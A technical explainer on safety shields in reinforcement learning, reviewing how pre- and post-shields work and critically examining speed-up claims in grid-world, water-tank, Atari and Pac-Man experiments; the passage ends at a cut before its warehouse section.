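# Safety shields in reinforcement learning: do they save training, and what do tests in games show?

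## What a shield does and how learning speed is counted

A safety shield is a component that stops a reinforcement learning agent from carrying out unsafe actions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by rewards. This is a problem when errors do harm. For example, an agent that learns about crashes by crashing is hard to train on a real drone. The first work on shields for such agents appeared in 2018, and early tests used computer games.

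Shields are meant to keep agents safe, but researchers also report that shielded agents learn faster. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by several of the method's developers, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) list faster learning as one of shielding's two main advantages. They explain that the agent wastes no experience on the unsafe parts of its environment and gathers more in the safe parts. They also warn that a shield can slow learning. Whether a shield speeds up or slows learning depends on the task, and the size of any speedup depends to a surprising degree on what the experimenter counts.

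### A corridor as a small game

A simple example is a game set in a corridor of ten cells, with an exit after the tenth. In each cell, the player steps on either a left or a right floor tile. One tile holds and lets the player move to the next cell or, from the tenth, through the exit. The other gives way, and the player falls and the game ends. The tiles look alike, and their layout is the same in every game.

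The cell where the player stands is called the state, and choosing the left or the right tile is an action. Each action takes one step. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a number such as 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. An episode is one game from start to end, and its length varies because the player can fall in any cell.

The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In the notation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from the start is

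G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a player who gets through the corridor in ten steps has a return of 0.99⁹, about 0.91, and one who falls has a return of 0.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent starts with a poor policy and, as it improves it, must balance using what it already knows against exploration, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to act at random in a small share of steps, such as 5%, and take the action that looks best in the rest. Q-learning, a simple and popular algorithm, keeps a table of the estimated return for every pair of state and action and updates these estimates as the agent gains experience.

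The mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the corridor they are all 0 or 1. If the tiles were slippery, a step onto the solid tile might succeed with probability 0.9 and end in a fall with probability 0.1. The agent normally knows none of these numbers and has to learn from samples.

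### Pre-shields and post-shields

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a shield as a function that maps each state to a set of allowed actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives an equivalent definition, which assigns every pair of state and action a 1 for safe or a 0 for unsafe. For the corridor, the shield is a table of ten entries, each allowing only the solid tile.

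This table is usually computed from a safety model, a simplified description of the environment. An algorithm uses the model to work out which actions could break the safety specification, a precise statement of what must not happen. The model can omit anything that has no bearing on safety, such as the position of the goal, but it must include every danger. If a rotten tile is missing from the model, the shield will let the player step on it. As Könighofer and colleagues stress, the guarantee holds only relative to the model.

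A shield can act at two points in the loop between agent and environment. A pre-shield (early papers call it "preemptive") acts before the choice:

1. The shield reads the current state and gives the agent the list of allowed actions.
2. The agent picks one action from that list.
3. The environment carries out the action and returns the next state and the reward.
4. The agent updates its policy, and the loop starts again.

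A post-shield ("post-posed" in early papers) acts after it:

1. The agent reads the current state and picks any action it likes.
2. The shield checks the action. It passes a safe one on and replaces an unsafe one.
3. The environment carries out whatever the shield passed on and returns the next state and the reward.
4. The agent updates its policy, and the loop starts again.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines pre-shields and post-shields as functions. A pre-shield takes a state and returns a set of allowed actions, while a post-shield takes a state and the agent's chosen action and returns the action to execute. The pre-shield's output is a mask, a row of yes-or-no entries with one for each action, so it needs a learning algorithm that accepts masks. Several standard algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm,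 but the user has to supply a rule for replacing unsafe actions. The replacement can be a fixed harmless action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. If no action is safe enough, Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows the least unsafe ones available.

When a post-shield replaces an action, the training program needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the agent in cell 3 picks the rotten tile, the post-shield substitutes the solid one, and the player reaches the exit. If the program credits the reward to the rotten tile, the agent learns that the rotten tile is a good choice. Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise crediting the action that the shield passed to the game. They also note that a carelessly implemented post-shield slows exploration because it keeps replacing the agent's choices.

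A shield can operate during training, during later use, or both, and the timing affects performance as well as safety. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that got one only after training. The first group learned a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits, while the second sometimes learned strategies that the shield then kept interrupting.

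As long as the shield stays fixed, the shield and environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs will still converge. It will converge to the best policy that the shield permits, which may not be the best policy overall. This theoretical guarantee doesn't cover how fast the algorithm learns.

### Episodes, steps, scores and violations

An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of performance. Experimenters measure this by counting the episodes or steps the agent takes to reach a target score, or by averaging its score over a fixed number of training episodes. They often also count violations, which are events that break the safety specification.

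An agent that picks tiles at random in the corridor chooses correctly ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so its first success comes in episode 1,024 on average. Episodes average just under 2 steps, because the agent always takes a first step, takes a second with probability 1/2, a third with probability 1/4, and so on up to the tenth. Reaching the first success therefore takes 2,046 steps on average.

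With a shield, the same agent has only one tile to choose from in each cell, so it reaches the exit in its first episode, after 10 steps. The shield reduces the number of episodes 1,024-fold and the number of steps about 205-fold. These figures differ by a factor of five because an unshielded episode lasts about 2 steps and a shielded one lasts 10.

Both figures also overstate the shield's advantage, because a random agent never learns from a fall. Suppose the unshielded agent receives a penalty for falling and remembers what each tile did. It falls at most once per cell, and in half of the cells it guesses right the first time. On average it reaches the exit in its sixth episode, after 37.5 steps. Compared with this agent, the shield reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 6 and the number of steps by a factor of 3.75. The thousandfold advantage came from a reward so sparse that the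 agent had nothing to learn from until it had succeeded. Könighofer and colleagues expect shields to help most when rewards are sparse.

Counting episodes can also make a shield appear to speed up learning when it doesn't. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 steps of practice with or without a shield. Without the shield, it dies often and its episodes last 20 steps, so it reaches its target after 500 episodes. If the shield keeps it alive for 100 steps per episode, it reaches the target after 100 episodes. A learning curve plotted against episodes would show a fivefold speed-up, even though the agent needed the same amount of experience in both cases.

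People who compare learning algorithms on Atari games have known about this problem for years. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) found that the first Atari benchmarks trained every agent for a fixed number of episodes, and warned that this "can be misleading". In many games a better player lasts longer, so an agent that improves early also gets more training data, which widens its lead. The paper recommended counting game frames instead. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example. One agent spends 9,999 steps of its first episode exploring a maze thoroughly, while another happens to reach the goal after 100. If learning is counted by episodes, the explorer looks far quicker in the second episode, but a count of steps might show hardly any difference.

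Shields are especially prone to this distortion because they are designed to prevent early deaths. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) plots average Pac-Man scores for every ten training episodes and attributes the shielded agent's faster learning to fewer restarts. Fewer restarts usually mean longer episodes. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts both episodes and steps. Shielded agents usually needed about as many of each as unshielded ones to reach a similar level. In a few tasks they did worse, probably because the shield had made each episode longer. They also took much more computing time because building the shield was slow, and neither count includes that time.

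Longer episodes can still help an agent learn. In the corridor, the agent reaches the reward only in a ten-step episode, however many two-step episodes it runs. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) makes this point about tasks with sparse rewards, where a shield improves learning by making episodes longer. Counting steps can show whether this has happened, because if the longer episodes carry better information, the shielded agent will need fewer steps as well as fewer episodes.

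An average score over a fixed number of episodes has a different weakness. While the shield is on, the score reflects both the agent's skill and the shield's protection. If two random agents play 100 games in the corridor, one with a shield and one without, the shielded agent averages 1 point per game and the other about 0.001, yet neither has learned anything. In the Snake experiments of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the shielded agent's reward was high from the start of training, which is a sign of good protection but little evidence of how fast the agent learned.

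Violations are simpler to interpret, at least where each one ends the game. The random agent in the corridor falls 1,023 times on average before its first success, and the shielded agent never falls. For someone training a real machine, the number of violations may well matter most, even if the shield saves no steps.

Any of these measures also needs several runs, each a complete training from one random seed, because results vary widely by chance. About one unshielded random agent in twenty gets through the corridor within its first 53 episodes, and about one in twenty is still falling after 3,000. Patterson and colleagues trained 30 copies of one simple algorithm on one maze and found large differences between the best and the worst. Comparing a single shielded run with a single unshielded one therefore proves very little.

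### When a shield does not help

A shield reduces the training needed when a task is hard because of danger. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that has to deliver a package on a grid while a second drone may try to collide with it. The difficult part was avoiding the second drone, which the shield handled. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took, and it never had a collision. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

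If a wrong tile sends the player back to cell 1 instead of into a pit, nothing in the game is unsafe, so the shield allows every action. With or without the shield, a random agent still needs 2,046 steps on average to get ten choices right in a row. The task now takes one episode either way, which is another reason to be wary of counting episodes. Real tasks lie somewhere between this corridor and the one with pits.

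A shield can also block the most rewarding route. In Brorholt and colleagues' crossroads test, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road where it risks slipping into an unsafe state. Each road takes 100 steps. When the shield's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, was 100 or more, the trained agent earned 5.12 and none of its episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it earned 9.57 and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, exactly as for an agent with no shield. In another of their tests, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. These are averages over 100 runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

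In such cases the shield still does its job despite the lower reward, since it provides the safety the user asked for. But if the target score can only be reached by the forbidden route, the shielded agent will never reach it, however long it trains, and "episodes to target" is undefined. The drone demonstrations show that the strictness of the shield can determine the outcome. In a second grid, where wind might blow the drone into a building, a shield that tolerated no risk of a crash within 20 steps forced the agent to take the longest path and led to a lower final reward. Shields that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than either the strict shield or no shield.

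An inaccurate shield may block actions that are both safe and optimal. This error can persist when the shield relies on estimates from the agent's own experience, as in the work of Brorholt and colleagues. If the first estimates are too pessimistic, the shield closes off large parts of the environment, and the agent never collects the data that would correct those estimates. To address this, they let the agent's occasional random actions ignore the shield, which reduced safety somewhat.

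Finally, an agent may never learn about dangers it never meets. In the corridor, a Q-learning agent with a pre-shield learns only about the solid tiles. Without the shield it will probably still cross safely, because the solid tiles now have positive estimates and the rotten ones are still at their initial value of zero. If it keeps acting at random in 5% of its steps, though, it will fall in about 22% of its games. An agent with a badly integrated post-shield does much worse. Whenever it picked a rotten tile, the shield saved it and the program credited the rotten tile, so the agent now rates both tiles equally. Without the shield, its chance of crossing safely is again 1 in 1,024.

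Experience with danger may also teach an agent something general about its task, which Könighofer and colleagues mention as one reason shields sometimes slow learning. But in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents that had trained under a shield for 1,000 episodes still performed better after the shield was removed, because they had already found the rare reward.

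### Unsafe actions and useless actions

Some actions are harmless but waste time. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, brought these into the same framework as unsafe actions. They call an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to the best possible return. The idea came from earlier work on faster training, which was not about safety. If a person can tell in advance that an action is pointless, the agent need not try it.

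We can see the effect of each kind of removal by giving the corridor player a third action, waiting, which uses up a step and changes nothing. A random agent chooses each of the three actions with equal probability.

| Actions left to the agent | Average episodes to first success | Average steps to first success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advance, wait, fall | 1,024 | 3,069 |
| Advance, fall (useless action removed) | 1,024 | 2,046 |
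| Advance, wait (unsafe action removed) | 1 | 20 |
| Advance (both removed) | 1 | 10 |

Removing the useless action, waiting, cuts the number of steps by a third, or by half if a shield is already in place. It doesn't change the number of episodes or make training safer. An ordinary shield blocks the fall but allows waiting, because waiting breaks no rule.

Politowicz and colleagues remove both unsafe and non-permissible actions with a single post-shield. To justify this, they assume that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, which makes unsafe actions a subset of the non-permissible ones. They also restrict the analysis to environments without chance. The assumption about unsafe actions fits the corridor once a fall carries a penalty, but not crossroads, where the risky road earns the highest reward and safety therefore conflicts with a high score.

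They tested the method on three tasks and reported speed in episodes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the shielded agent converged in 200 episodes, while the unshielded one had not converged by episode 500. In a lane-keeping simulation, the shielded agent took 40 episodes and the unshielded one significantly more. In the video game FlappyBird, where a bird has to pass through gaps between pipes, the shielded agent took 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750. That difference of about 11% still saved more than 20 hours of computing.

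The rules behind these results include a lot of guidance on how to play. The FlappyBird shield forbids flapping when the bird is above the gap and forbids not flapping when it is below. Because the game has only two actions, the shield chooses the action whenever the bird is outside the height of the gap. The CartPole shield likewise chooses the direction of the push once the pole is tilted more than 3 degrees and still falling. Since CartPole gives a point for every step the pole stays up, a better agent also plays longer episodes, so the saving in steps is probably smaller than the saving in episodes.

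Politowicz and colleagues also compared their method with an older shield that allowed only actions leading to a precomputed set of safe states. In FlappyBird, the older shield prevented every unsafe action, but the agent never learned to play. They call the shield a "crutch" that the agent relied on instead of learning. That may be right, but their version of the older method also credited rewards to the agent's original choice rather than to the action that replaced it, and this error alone could have prevented learning. The comparison with unshielded agents also doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from removing dangerous actions and how much from removing pointless ones. Separating the two effects would require training more agents, each with only one kind of action removed, as in the middle rows of the table.

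## The first tests: grid worlds, driving, a water tank and Seaquest

In 2015, Bloem and three co-authors proposed shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues then attached a shield to a learning agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, released as a preprint in 2017 and published in revised form at the AAAI conference in 2018. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method based on a theorem prover, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

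Alshiekh and colleagues aimed to make learning safe, and they also reported that most of their shielded agents learned faster. Their experiments are small, and the evidence for the speed-up is weaker than it looks, partly because of how the agents learned from the shield's corrections.

### Computing a shield for a water tank

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know, so the agent has to learn which levels keep it low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

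The safety specification puts these rules into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and XX means "two steps from now":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Under the second line, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for two more steps. The third line is the same rule for opening.

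An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whatever the rules depend on. For the tank, it tracks how long the valve has been open or closed, using six states: one second, two seconds, and three or more seconds for each setting. The safety model is a second automaton with 100 states, one for each whole litre from 0 to 99. In this model, the water level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is closed. The model leaves out the heater because energy use doesn't affect safety.

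The algorithm then combines the two automata into a safety game between the agent and an opponent who controls everything else. In each round, the opponent picks a water level that the model permits and the agent sets the valve. The agent loses if it breaks a rule. The game has 602 states. Six valve states times 100 water levels gives 600, and the other two are for failure and for events that the model rules out, such as a sudden gain of 10 litres. Such an event counts as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work where the model is correct.

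The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, however the opponent plays. To find it, the algorithm works backwards from failure:

- Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is between 1 and 2 litres. Opening the valve breaks the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may take the level below 1 litre, which the automaton counts as dry. This state is lost.
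- Suppose the valve has been closed for one second and the level is between 2 and 3 litres. It has to stay closed, which may lead to the state above. This state is lost too.
- Suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds and the level is between 3 and 4 litres. Closing it may lead to the state above, but leaving it open is safe. This state is in the winning region, and the shield blocks "close" there.

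The algorithm repeats this until it finds no more lost states, and its running time is proportional to the size of the game. In every winning state, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The upper limit follows in the same way. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to 2 litres can flow in each second. If nobody draws water, the level can rise by 6 litres. From 94 litres it could reach 100, which the specification forbids, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

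Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that such a shield never blocks more than it has to. Every action it blocks could lead to a violation, whatever the agent did next, in some environment consistent with the safety model and everything observed so far. The violation need not be likely, though. Closing the valve at 3 litres does harm only if the outflow stays close to its maximum for three seconds in a row, but the shield blocks it even if this almost never happens.

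### Ranked actions and credit for a rejected choice

The preprint describes both pre-shields and post-shields, while the conference version describes only post-shields. In the post-shield they describe, the agent can submit a ranking of several actions instead of a single action. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action. If every ranked action is unsafe, the shield picks a safe one from outside the ranking.

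The agent updates its estimate for the executed action with the reward it receives. For the rejected actions, Alshiekh and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- **Penalty rule:** each rejected action gets a negative reward. The agent learns that the action is bad without ever breaking the specification.
- **Shared-reward rule:** each rejected action gets the same reward as the action that replaced it.

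With shared rewards, the agent in the corridor game would learn to rate a rotten tile as highly as the solid one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will always replace the unsafe choice with a safe one, but the shield then has to stay on after training. They say it must also stay on under the penalty rule, since nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

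Under either rule, the agent can learn about several actions from one step. Suppose a robot stands in a dead end with walls to the north, west and east, and ranks those three directions. The shield rejects all three and moves the robot south. The robot then updates its estimates for all four directions, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent updates one estimate per step.

### What happened in each experiment

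In a 9 by 9 grid world, a robot trained with tabular Q-learning had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. In the preprint, it was also forbidden to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A shielded agent that ranked three actions and was penalised for rejected ones never had a negative reward and tended to learn faster than an agent without a shield. The ordinary unshielded agent still reached the same maximum reward, but another unshielded agent, which received a much larger penalty for violations, did not.

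The second grid had 15 by 9 cells, two regions to visit and an opponent circling the centre. Alshiekh and colleagues again used tabular Q-learning and compared an unshielded agent with four shielded ones. The shielded agents ranked either one or three actions, with or without penalties. Only the agent that ranked three actions without penalties found the best path, and the other three shielded agents settled on worse ones.

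In the driving test, a simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The agent was a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network. At each step the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so it needed about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead. The shield received a signal when a wall was less than 60 pixels away, early enough to steer clear. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

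In the water tank test, agents learned with either Q-learning or SARSA, a similar algorithm that bases its updates on the action the agent actually takes next. All of them reached an optimal policy, with or without a shield, but the shielded agents did so significantly faster.

The preprint also includes a test on the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, picks up divers, and avoids or destroys objects. A deep Q-network learned from the screen images, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield enforced two rules. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface without divers on board while it still had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations but did not change the agent's learning performance. This is unsurprising, since neither rule covers the objects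 that the submarine has to avoid. Researchers later tested other shields on Seaquest.

The conference version replaces the Seaquest experiment with a maze of 18 by 5 cells modelled on Pac-Man, where the agent has to visit every cell without meeting a ghost. Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shielded agent, which used an approximate form of Q-learning, always cleared the maze, starting with the first episode. The protection is impressive, but the result shows little about learning speed because the agent succeeded before it had time to learn.

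The authors changed their conclusion along with the experiments. In the preprint, they wrote that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test and that learning improved in most. In the conference version, they wrote that learning improved in every test.

### How much of the speed-up came from blocking

Alshiekh and colleagues do not report how many runs they averaged in any of these experiments, so each curve may show a single training run. The random seed is unlikely to explain the large differences, such as one car never crashing while another still does, but it could explain why one of four shielded agents found the best path on the 15-by-9 grid.

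The researchers also plotted every result as reward per episode. In the driving test, a crash ended the episode and every step in the right direction earned a reward. A car that the shield kept on the road could therefore get more reward and more practice per episode, even if it learned no faster per step.

In the grid worlds, part of the shielded agents' advantage may also come from extra updates. Whenever the shield corrected a choice, the agent updated at least two actions if it had ranked one, and up to four if it had ranked three. The unshielded agent had no corrections to learn from. Counting steps instead of episodes would not reveal this difference, because all the updates from a correction happen within one step.

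The 15-by-9 grid offers some evidence that the updates mattered. The two agents without penalties had the same shield, but only the one that ranked three actions found the best path. If the difference is real, blocking alone cannot explain it. The agent with the longer ranking made more updates per correction, and it was also more likely to get a replacement that it rated highly. The published curves for the grid worlds don't include an agent with a pre-shield, which would have been a useful comparison because it chooses only among safe actions and makes one update per step.

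The water tank is the best evidence for a real speed-up. Shielded and unshielded agents reached the same final performance, and the shield helped with two learning algorithms. It may have helped because an unshielded agent has to discover the three-second rule by breaking it. But the tank has only two actions, so if its agents also updated both the rejected and the executed action, each correction taught them about every action available in that state.

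### Later evidence on penalties

On the 15-by-9 grid, both agents with penalties ended up on a worse path, and Alshiekh and colleagues offer no explanation. Researchers have since tried penalties elsewhere, including in Snake, and in a larger comparison penalties helped. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained agents to stabilise a simulated four-rotor drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. When the safety mechanism replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, agents did best if they credited their original choice with the reward minus a penalty. These agents also did better than the average unshielded agent and needed the fewest corrections.

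In that test, agents that learned from the executed action, either instead of the rejected one or in addition to it, did worse. This conflicts with the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to credit the executed action. The type of algorithm may explain some of the conflict. Krasowski and colleagues point out that some algorithms are designed to learn only from actions that their current policy chose, which excludes actions substituted by a shield. Tabular Q-learning has no such restriction, so results from the quadrotor may not apply to the grid worlds.

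More recent work explains why it can be harmful to give a rejected action the same reward as its replacement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied safety filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions then lead to the same safe action and earn the same return, so the agent can't tell whether its choice was slightly or very wrong. They call this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) adds that aliasing can lead agents to overvalue unsafe choices whose consequences the filter corrected. Its method therefore trains the final policy only on the safe actions that were carried out, which is sensible when the policy will later have to work without the filter.

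### Why the convergence proof says nothing about speed

Alshiekh and colleagues also argue that learning still converges under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Each state of this MDP combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions from this MDP, while a post-shield keeps them but gives them the effects of the actions that replace them.

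The argument has two conditions. First, if every action in a ranking is unsafe, the shield must choose the replacement by a fixed rule or from fixed probabilities. Otherwise, the combined process would change over time. Second, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state wherever it changes the effect of an action. In the water tank, choosing "close" at 50 litres works if the valve has been open for ten seconds, but the shield overrides it if the valve has been open for only one. An agent that sees only the water level could not tell which would happen.

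Convergence only describes where learning ends up after unlimited experience. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) proves an upper bound on the number of steps Q-learning needs to make accurate estimates for every pair of state and action. The main part of the bound is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps that the agent spends on the pair it tries least often. A second part depends on how quickly the agent's movements become independent of where it started. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 1/μ part is much larger than the second when the estimates have to be very accurate.

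A shield can raise or lower μ. In a grid with 100 cells and four directions, an agent that tries all 400 pairs equally often has a 1/μ of 400. A pre-shield that removes one direction in every cell leaves 300 pairs, and 1/μ falls to 300 if the agent still tries them equally often. But if the shield also blocks the direct route to one cell, and the agent then enters that cell only once in 10,000 steps, 1/μ rises to at least 10,000. In both cases the combined process is an MDP and Q-learning converges. The bound covers accuracy for every pair, though, and an agent may find a good policy long before it reaches that accuracy.

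*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a filter that blocks an action only if a future failure could no longer be ruled out after it. An agent trained and used with such a filter can come as close as desired to the best return that any perfectly safe policy could achieve. The paper leaves the speed of convergence to future work.

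Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car, with five runs per method, and counted the steps it took to learn. In one task, the car had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. It learned in substantially fewer steps when a filter simulated an emergency stop before allowing each action. In the other task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or the wall, and the filter saved much less training. They suggest that the shortest way to the goal often avoided the obstacles anyway, so there was little unsafe exploration to remove.

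## Pac-Man and Snake: shields that weigh the risk of each move

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In a game with unpredictable opponents, this can leave the agent with no allowed action. A Pac-Man ghost might turn towards the player at every junction, so in many positions no move rules out capture. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) estimates how likely capture is after each move and blocks only moves that are much riskier than the safest one.

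The work first appeared in 2018 as the preprint *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. According to the abstracts of both versions, learning needed "orders of magnitude fewer episodes". The experiments show large gains in safety and score, but they don't measure how many episodes the agents needed to learn.

### How the Pac-Man shield calculates risk

The player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. It gets 10 points for each dot and loses 1 point for each step. The player gets 500 points for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it, and either one ends the game.

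To build the shield, Jansen and colleagues first modeled each ghost's behavior by counting its moves in small mazes. They assumed that a ghost reacts to the player's approximate distance and direction, not to the player's exact position. If a ghost reached a junction 200 times while the player was near and to the north, and it turned north 150 of those times, the model gives it a 0.75 probability of turning north in that situation. Since the model doesn't depend on exact positions, it also works in other mazes.

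These probabilities and a map of the maze make up the safety model, an MDP whose states record where the player and the ghosts are and whose turn it is. The model leaves out the dots because they have no effect on capture. Each dot is either present or eaten, so including it would double the number of states. For the classic maze, leaving the dots out reduces that number from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹².

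A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such models, then calculates the risk of each move. A move's risk is the lowest probability of capture within 10 steps that the player can still achieve after making it.

For example, suppose the player can go west or east. In the west corridor, a ghost will appear with probability 0.05 and the player will have no way out, so the risk of going west is 0.05. In the east corridor, a ghost will appear with probability 0.1, but the player can then turn back, with a 0.5 probability of capture, or take a side exit, with a 0.2 probability of capture. The model checker calculates the risk for the safer option, the side exit, so the risk of going east is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

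The calculation stops at 10 steps because, with no time limit, the probability of capture is often 1 for every move, which would make the comparison useless. Errors in the ghost model also add up over longer horizons.

To save computing time, Jansen and colleagues calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the captures were independent. If one ghost catches the player with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28. This can underestimate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another. For example, when two ghosts approach from opposite ends of a corridor, the player could escape either one alone, so both separate risks may be zero even though the player is trapped.

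### A threshold relative to the safest move

The shield compares each move with the safest one available. It allows a move if

δ × (risk of the move) ≤ (risk of the safest move)

where δ is a risk threshold between 0 and 1. In the example, the safest move is east, with a risk of 0.02. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks the west corridor, because 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 is more than 0.02. With δ = 0.4, it allows the west corridor, because 0.4 × 0.05 is exactly 0.02. A higher δ therefore makes the shield stricter. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest moves, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

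This rule always allows the safest move, so the agent always has an option. However, the shield can allow a very dangerous move when the alternatives are also bad. With δ = 0.5, it blocks a move with a risk of 0.05 if the safest move has a risk of 0.02, but allows one with a risk of 0.8 if the safest has a risk of 0.4. The exact value of δ matters only when every move has some risk. If any move has none, the shield blocks every move that does, even if the risk is one in a million, for any δ above zero.

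Jansen and colleagues don't report which δ they used. They also lowered δ whenever the agent's score stopped improving, and restored it once the agent made progress again. So the shield's strictness could change during training, and the convergence argument applies only to fixed shields.

Each calculated risk assumes that the player will act as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing forces it to. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a shield that has a fixed risk limit of 0.1. In each of four steps, the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The shield allows an action if the agent could take it and still keep the risk from that step on within the limit. The risky action passes this test every time, because the agent could always play safe later. An agent that takes the risky action in all four steps fails with probability 1 −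 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Risks can build up in the same way under the relative rule whenever every move carries some risk. Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter calculation that assumes the player will make the worst choices afterwards. It would guarantee a limit on the total risk, but it might block every move.

### Results in four mazes

Jansen and colleagues trained agents with and without a shield for 300 episodes in mazes of different sizes. The table gives averages over training and the time one processor took to build the shield.

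| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Time to build shield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 584 s |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1,072 s |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.79 | −40.52 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 3,681 s |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.25 | 339.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19,941 s |

In the smallest maze, the shielded agent won about 252 of its 300 games and the unshielded agent about 12. Jansen and colleagues don't report how many runs they averaged, but a gap this large is unlikely to be luck.

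Most of the extra score in that maze came from avoiding capture. A win adds 500 points and a capture subtracts 500, so a win rate of 0.04 contributes −460 points per game on average and a win rate of 0.84 contributes 340. That difference accounts for 800 of the 895 points separating the two agents, and the other 95 came from dots and steps.

In the largest maze, both agents lost almost every game, so they received the same final penalty and the whole 469-point gap came from dots and steps. If the shielded agent also survived longer, it must have collected at least 47 more dots per game to produce that gap. The shield didn't prevent capture, but it delayed it long enough to raise the score.

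Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a 10-step horizon can't keep three or four ghosts from eventually surrounding the player. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also have contributed to the decline, since that method misses cases where several ghosts trap the player together. The mazes got larger as the number of ghosts increased, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from each change.

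Building the shield took about 10 minutes for the smallest maze and 5.5 hours for the largest, which required 269,426 separate model-checking calculations. These calculations could be split across several processors.

### The warehouse

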